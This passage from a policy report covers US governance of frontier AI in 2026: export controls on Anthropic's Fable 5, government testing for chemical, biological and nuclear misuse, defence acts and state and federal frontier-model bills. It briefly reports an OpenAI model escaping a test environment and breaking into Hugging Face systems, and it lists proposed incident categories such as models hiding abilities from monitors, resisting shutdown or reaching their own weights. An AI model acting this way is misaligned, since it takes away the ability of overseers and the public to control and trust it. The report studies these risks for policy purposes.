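| Could the company refuse? | No, it faced criminal and civil penalties | Yes, according to the White House | Not applicable |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; approved organisations had Mythos 5 from 26 June | Around 20 companies | Organisations in Daybreak Access |
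| When general access began | Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Planned for 9 July | Planned for the days after 3 September |

### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system makes an activity illegal without the government's permission. Lutnick's first letter created one for two models by that definition, because he required Anthropic to apply for a licence and threatened to punish it if it did not. The White House's statement that companies need no permission is true of the June order, but Anthropic did need permission between 12 and 30 June.

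It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 was voluntary. The White House says that all its testing and meetings with companies are voluntary and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also described its preview as voluntary, and it began working with officials on the release before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain its cooperation. But officials made their request while Anthropic's models were offline, and OpenAI told the government that it did not want to keep releasing models in this way.

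Critics on both sides of the regulation debate think the label "voluntary" is misleading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the arrangement amounts to "soft compliance", since a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for clear rules instead of ad hoc instructions that keep changing.

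Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stricter rules than Thierer does, but it also objects to the secrecy. "This is not a handshake deal with tech companies," it said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). It sees the framework as a rulebook for protecting the public and thinks it cannot work if only the companies have read it.

The informal system lets officials respond within days to an unexpected model and drop a restriction just as quickly. GPT-5.6 reached the public sooner than it might have under a formal application process. But the system also lets officials treat similar companies differently. Anthropic received a legal order, while two weeks later OpenAI received a request for a model that officials considered comparable.

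People suspected a vendetta against Anthropic because the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, since it suggests that officials were worried about the models' capabilities and not only about the company. The difference in treatment may also reflect timing, because Anthropic had already released its models and, according to officials, had refused to withdraw them. The government has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot rule out favouritism.

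### A power to stop a release

A few days before the first letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power, as part of a transparent process set by statute.

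The reason for such a power is that a developer earns money from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Under the June order, officials who learn of a serious danger can only ask the developer to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Trump supporters who signed Steve Bannon's letter would probably find that inadequate.

Export controls are a poor way to regulate the release of frontier models. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners' access to Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the model from Americans too because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. A company that checked passports could have kept selling the model to every American, including criminals. Export controls also don't address dangers unrelated to foreign access.

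The case against a formal power is that officials may use it badly. The Fable 5 dispute supports this worry. Officials shut down a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use, apparently because of a technique that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

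But the dispute also shows that the government can already stop a release without a specific law. A statute could limit this power as well as grant it. It could require officials to compare a model with those already available, show the developer their evidence, act within a fixed time and defend the decision before a judge. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to turn access to models on and off. Less ambitiously, Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control based on technical thresholds, using an existing temporary category for items not yet on its main list. Every developer would then at least know which models concern the government.

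According to Gao, Google has instead proposed that an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary safety audits. This could provide the outside assessment that Amodei wants and keep the testers separate from the officials who decide on releases, but it would not help if a developer declined an audit.

Any of these arrangements would work better with more public evidence. Release decisions are a good place to apply the Federation of American Scientists' principle that people should be able to verify that evidence. After restricting a model's release, the government could publish what kind of task the model had performed, which other models could do the same, what the developer changed and how well the change worked.

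Anthropic's report of 30 June covered all four points without revealing the prompts or the vulnerable program. This suggests that such an account would not help attackers, although officials might object that it would. Anthropic was the company under investigation, however, and the government has published no comparable account.

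## Testing for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse since 2025

Officials intervened in the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 mainly because of what the models could do in cyberattacks. Government specialists also test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but no public presidential order or memorandum requires them to. Since President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, this testing has depended on the Commerce Department's instructions to CAISI and on companies' cooperation.

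### Who tests, and under what duty

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order does not contain the words "chemical", "biological" or "nuclear". In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) wrote that the tests officials completed in August measure hacking ability.

The public part of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not direct anyone to test models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse or to report the results. The closest provision provides for partnerships to protect companies' AI. Officials could presumably use these partnerships to examine weapons risks too.

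Trump also ordered a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues". It could require the Energy Department to continue testing models for nuclear misuse, or set the level of risk at which officials must warn the White House. It could also omit chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Even if the annex requires tests, a company could refuse to provide its model.

CAISI's mandate from the Commerce Secretary covers biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST did not mention any type of weapon when it announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but The Guardian's *US and Tech Firms Strike Deal to Review AI Models* (2026) reported that the reviews would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI's agreement has a similar scope. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI had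 by then spent more than a year evaluating the company's models in "cyber, chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains", and UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025.

CAISI must therefore lead these tests, but the federal government does not require companies to take part. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear and radiological testing. Its best-documented partner is Anthropic.

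### What each kind of test can show

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to measure a model's potential for misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts and uplift trials with human participants. Developers and governments also test a model's safeguards.

Automated tests are cheap and easy to repeat. One of the most widely used is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, some with images. Experts average 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in early 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a slightly updated version in September.

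Comparing models with experts helps interpret these scores, but a model that outscores virologists on questions is not necessarily a better virologist. Low scores are more informative, because a model that fails basic questions probably can't help much with a weapon. Once models pass, the test can no longer show whether they are dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated tests for the most serious level of biological risk had largely reached this point.

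Red-teaming by experts covers more of the process. Specialists play the part of an attacker for hours or days, then rate how much the model helped. The panels are often small, so replacing one expert could noticeably change the result. For Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

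The result of an uplift trial depends on what the group without the model can use. Anthropic measures its models against the tools available in 2023. The AI company Reflection instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to find out what releasing Beam would add. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small, covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result.

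Both comparisons are reasonable. Reflection's approach shows whether a single release increases the help available to an attacker. However, if every developer compares its new model only with the last one, each release could add a little help and still pass, while the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline such as Anthropic's would reveal that growth.

Safeguard tests measure how easily a user can get a forbidden answer, not whether the answer would work. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on leading models and found that resistance varied substantially by company and subject. Several frontier models did not meet the group's minimum standard.

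### Novices at a computer

The first controlled studies found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over using the internet alone. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies used models that are now very old.

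*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Participants with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

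The models often did even better alone than participants did with their help, which means many participants either failed to get the most out of them or overruled correct answers. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom answered most of the written questions. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 4.16, but they are unlikely to account for an effect that large.

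*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, run for Amazon, that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the 527 participants had taken only a little relevant coursework. Some wrote an attack plan using a search engine, some wrote one with an unreleased model, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

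The researchers defined a "material" improvement in advance. It had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale (such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%), and appear in both new and revised plans.

| Type of weapon | Plans made with the model | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
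| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows why grading a model's answers is a poor substitute for an uplift trial. Experts rated most of the model's instruction highly, but the participants' plans did not improve enough to count as uplift, perhaps because a search engine already gave them much of the same information.

Amazon then retrained the model on examples of the radiological problem and updated its content filters. The model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested. This is one of the clearest public cases of a CBRN test leading to a change before release, and it came from Amazon's own study. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

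### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how AI assistance affects novices' hands-on laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

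Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

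The main result is only weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their later analysis of all the tasks combined put the likely effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done at a computer is unlikely.

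Participants' impressions also suggest that the models helped modestly. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with access to models found them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices struggled to spot these errors.

### What system cards report

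Developers usually describe their tests for chemical and biological misuse in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that these descriptions help outsiders review the methods. But the reports are often incomplete. Gupta and colleagues cite a proposed reporting standard whose creators found that no report met all its criteria.

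Anthropic's judgement, as reported in its system cards, changed as its models improved. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. By June 2026, it believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty.

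OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "High" level for biological and chemical risk, lower than the level it reached for cybersecurity, according to Notebookcheck.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the most detail on trials with trained people. Twenty biologists with doctorates worked on new biological procedures. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without, but graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In a separate trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical mistakes out of 18. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, compared with 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, so the higher average doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was worse.

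Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning sign. It lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, on the grounds that this better reflected the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. Neither model would have met the original threshold, so the change did not affect the results. But Anthropic's decision means that its own future models would have to perform considerably better to trigger the warning.

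Government testers could check such decisions, but the cards contain very little about their work. Anthropic writes that CAISI and other agencies spent one week examining whether Opus 4.6 could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biology experts, but it does not report what they found. A week is much shorter than the 30 days that the June order allows for models with advanced hacking abilities. The card for Mythos 5.1 lists no government test among its chemical and biological evaluations, although CAISI may have run one that Anthropic did not describe.

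### The nuclear tests and the classifier

The NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear and radiological risks in early 2024, several months before President Biden assigned such testing to the Energy Department in NSM-25. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. The tests ran in a Top Secret cloud system, according to *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Anthropic does not run its own nuclear tests. It receives only general scores and guidance from the NNSA, and it publishes none of the results.

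After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The main obstacle was secrecy, because the NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share, which Anthropic used to build the classifier. Anthropic then ran artificial test prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. They repeated this process to improve the classifier.

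In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore worrying, since missing 5.2% of them accounted for the entire 3.8% error rate (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The share is far lower among real users, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has a harmless reason.

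The test's result of zero false alarms may also rest on a small number of harmless prompts. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If 300 prompts went into these figures, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Even at 1%, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless nuclear conversations.

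The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the tests on artificial prompts that the classifier works on people who are trying to misuse the model.

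Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers, though a classifier, like other filters, offers little protection for a model that people can download. In March 2026, the NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Neither side has published an account of what happened to the nuclear tests.

### How much risk the results show

Researchers who see a serious risk point to how quickly models have spread expert knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pool of people who could attempt harmful misuse of biology is growing. An exercise with Mythos 5.1 offers some evidence for this view. Teams of biologists, each helped by AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine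 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Sceptics reply that knowledge is rarely the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practice and enough time without being caught. The laboratory trial supports this view, even though its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The sceptics' case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because no model can supply the enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without help from a chatbot, as *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out.

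The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can be excellent at planning but little help at the laboratory bench. The sceptics' argument is less reassuring about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's red-teamers noticed the same thing with Mythos 5.1, whose mistakes included figures wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors, while others carried them forward.

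In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It is unclear from this wording whether the scientists intended to help develop weapons. Most of the large uplift studies have tested people with much less knowledge than a working scientist.

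The barrier posed by hands-on skill may also vary more between tasks than sceptics assume. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. The later tasks proved much harder than the researchers had predicted.

A larger laboratory trial would settle part of the dispute. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial should include people with a few years of training and use current models, since those in the 2025 trial are well behind the latest ones. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. If trained people with a model finished several times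 as often as those without one, it would be hard to argue that the need for practical skill keeps the risk low. If a trial of that size again found no clear difference, the case for burdensome restrictions on biology questions would be weaker.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack with AI might happen. Such predictions make people commit to a view, but only an attack would show who was right. The government may already have better evidence from its classified tests. It could publish whether trained people did better with a given model, and by roughly how much, without revealing the questions or answers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres with cleared staff check the government's cyber benchmark. The same centres could check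 its CBRN tests before officials publish such a summary.

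## What Congress and the states have enacted or proposed

In June 2026, President Trump ended NSM-25's bans on nine uses of AI without needing Congress's approval. If the bans had been in a statute, both chambers would have had to vote to repeal them. A statute can also bind private companies directly and require agencies to report to legislators.

Nguyen wanted Congress to enact NSPM-11's main safeguards, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the autonomous weapons rules once the Pentagon had revised them. Horowitz, who also assessed the memorandum, mentioned growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets. If that concern is justified, bans also need reporting requirements so that legislators can find out when an agency breaks them.

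### Military AI in the defence acts for 2024 to 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the Pentagon and authorise its spending. Legislators treat it as essential, so they attach many measures that might never pass alone. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describe how Congress has used three of these acts to learn more about autonomous weapons:

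- Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain why it did so.
- Under the 2025 act, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that skipped the senior review.
- Under the 2026 act, it must notify the committees of each waiver in an unclassified document, with a secret annex if necessary.

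Under the first duty, the committees should hear about the rewrite Trump ordered even if the Pentagon restricts the new text. The third duty has a gap because it only requires the Pentagon to give the "anticipated" length of a waiver. If the Pentagon waived the review for six months and then extended the waiver for three years, the committees might receive only the original notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver runs longer than expected.

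Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act contains the most detailed requirements so far for the Pentagon's other AI.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Form a team to write a standard method for assessing AI models | Team by 1 June 2026; method by 1 June 2027; assess major systems by 1 January 2028 |
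| 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 1534 | Form a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI | Task force by 1 April 2026; briefing by 1 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write security requirements for AI contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |

Section 1533 is the closest Congress has come to replacing the minimum practices that ended with NSM-25. Its assessment method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles, and assessments must be deeper for riskier uses. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, and it required assessments only of "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are already in operational use. A program that 40 officers use to choose bombing targets may therefore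 not need an assessment, although its mistakes would be far more serious than those of a writing assistant with 100,000 users, which would need one.

The schedule is also slow. The method is due 18 months after Trump signed the act, but he gave officials 120 days in NSPM-11 to speed up the purchase of new models. The Pentagon will probably buy several generations of models before it has to assess any with the new method.

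The senior committee must propose a policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and study how adversaries might use it. It has to meet only once every three months, and Congress gave it no staff or money of its own. As of 30 June 2026, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had set it up. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and that request may do more to keep the committee active than anything in the act.

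Under section 1513, contractors will have to protect AI systems from insiders, tampering and poisoned training data. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of these protections against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will weigh the two evenly, because Hegseth wrote in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

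The act also requires the intelligence agencies to create policies for testing common uses of AI for safety, fairness, lawfulness and other qualities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allowed waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

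### The act for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 act on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's version would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon's senior review into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Horowitz's hypothetical missile, which nobody can recall after launch, is acceptable under the current directive but would probably not meet the requirement that operators be able to stop it.

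The committee still supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text would require the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that each system works against an enemy who adapts, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses, and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

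Much of this came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) also describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority.

The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The department would have a year to update its policy, which would have to include a way to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. MeriTalk reported that the House version would also create a programme to track AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department, and a framework for deploying new models faster.

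The Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. If the final clause only repeated existing law, it would add as little as the surveillance ban in NSPM-11. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a House amendment to address surveillance that affects Fourth Amendment rights, along with weapons that lack meaningful human control, but its outcome is unclear.

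The committee versions also include measures to promote competition in AI procurement. More competition would make it easier to replace a supplier like Anthropic, but it would not settle whether a supplier may forbid certain uses. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that the Army licenses its Maven Smart System from Palantir instead of owning it. Some people fear contractors could restrict or switch off such systems.

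The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, the same reason Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Outside groups kept pressing for stronger AI rules. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, saw important gaps in civilian protection, and the Center for American Progress (2026), in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, called for strong limits in the final act.

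Both chambers released new versions of the defence authorisation bill on 8 December, with differences still to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act, which could also contain rules on surveillance. The clauses on autonomous weapons described above date from the summer, and none is law yet.

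### Federal bills on frontier models

The defence acts apply to the government as a user of AI. Four other proposals would put duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | What they look for | Can officials stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and others | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | Introduced September 2025; no vote known |
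| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors; CAISI also tests models | Whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether it follows it | The sponsors describe audits and disclosure, not approval | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Catastrophic risks and compliance | As above | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing duty | Serious incidents after release | No, but officials can order a shutdown after an incident | Introduced July 2026; no vote known |

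Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the only compulsory government tests among the four. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly could still release it. It also creates no special appeal process, so companies would have to rely on the ordinary courts.

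Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked Congress for a milder rule requiring developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, then hire a licensed auditor to check them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, adds that CAISI would get $100 million a year and test frontier models itself. The U.S. attorney general and state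 attorneys general would share enforcement, so a company could presumably defend itself in court.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would impose duties that depend on a developer's size, and would cover audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before two House committees.

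Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That seems slightly unfair to the Great American AI Act, which would require auditors to "ensure the adequacy" of a company's framework. The group has a stronger argument for wanting the government to set the standard, which is that without one, an auditor paid by the company has to decide what "adequate" means.

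### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced their bill on 23 July. An OpenAI model had recently escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the incident as a rallying cry for more regulation. In June, Moran had proposed a separate bill requiring developers to report safety incidents.

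The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems and offer them to others online. A system counts as very large if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, the number of operations needed to reach the threshold would rise even if the dollar figure stayed the same. The Department of Homeland Security could adjust the definitions each year.

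Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the model down. They would also have to report any of these incidents within 15 days:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful shutdown;
- a model acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
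- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when Lutnick restricted Fable 5.

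These powers would not have justified that restriction, however, because the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing. If government testers found before release that a model gives a trained biologist reliable help with a dangerous virus, the department could not order a shutdown on that evidence. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department's testers could report the same finding, but if the developer had cooperated, they could not stop the release either.

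The Kill Switch Act could also conflict with NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling AI that agencies depend on. The bill has no exception for copies on classified networks, so a developer might have to show one department that it can switch off its model while assuring another department that it can't.

Other senators have focused on the Pentagon's suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. An earlier bill, S. 4656, lists model behaviours that should concern the Pentagon, including deception and new abilities related to chemical or biological weapons.

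These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### State reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted reporting duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

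SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
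- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, so a developer does not have to count a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does not cover the Pentagon's use of AI.

California's threshold has the same weakness as the one in Biden's 2023 order, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it by Kaplan's figures. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish the law's report for new models below it.

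New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California allows 15 days for incident reports. New York's legislature originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amended the act to follow California's definition closely.

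Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could show whether companies follow their frameworks, which the public cannot tell from the frameworks alone.

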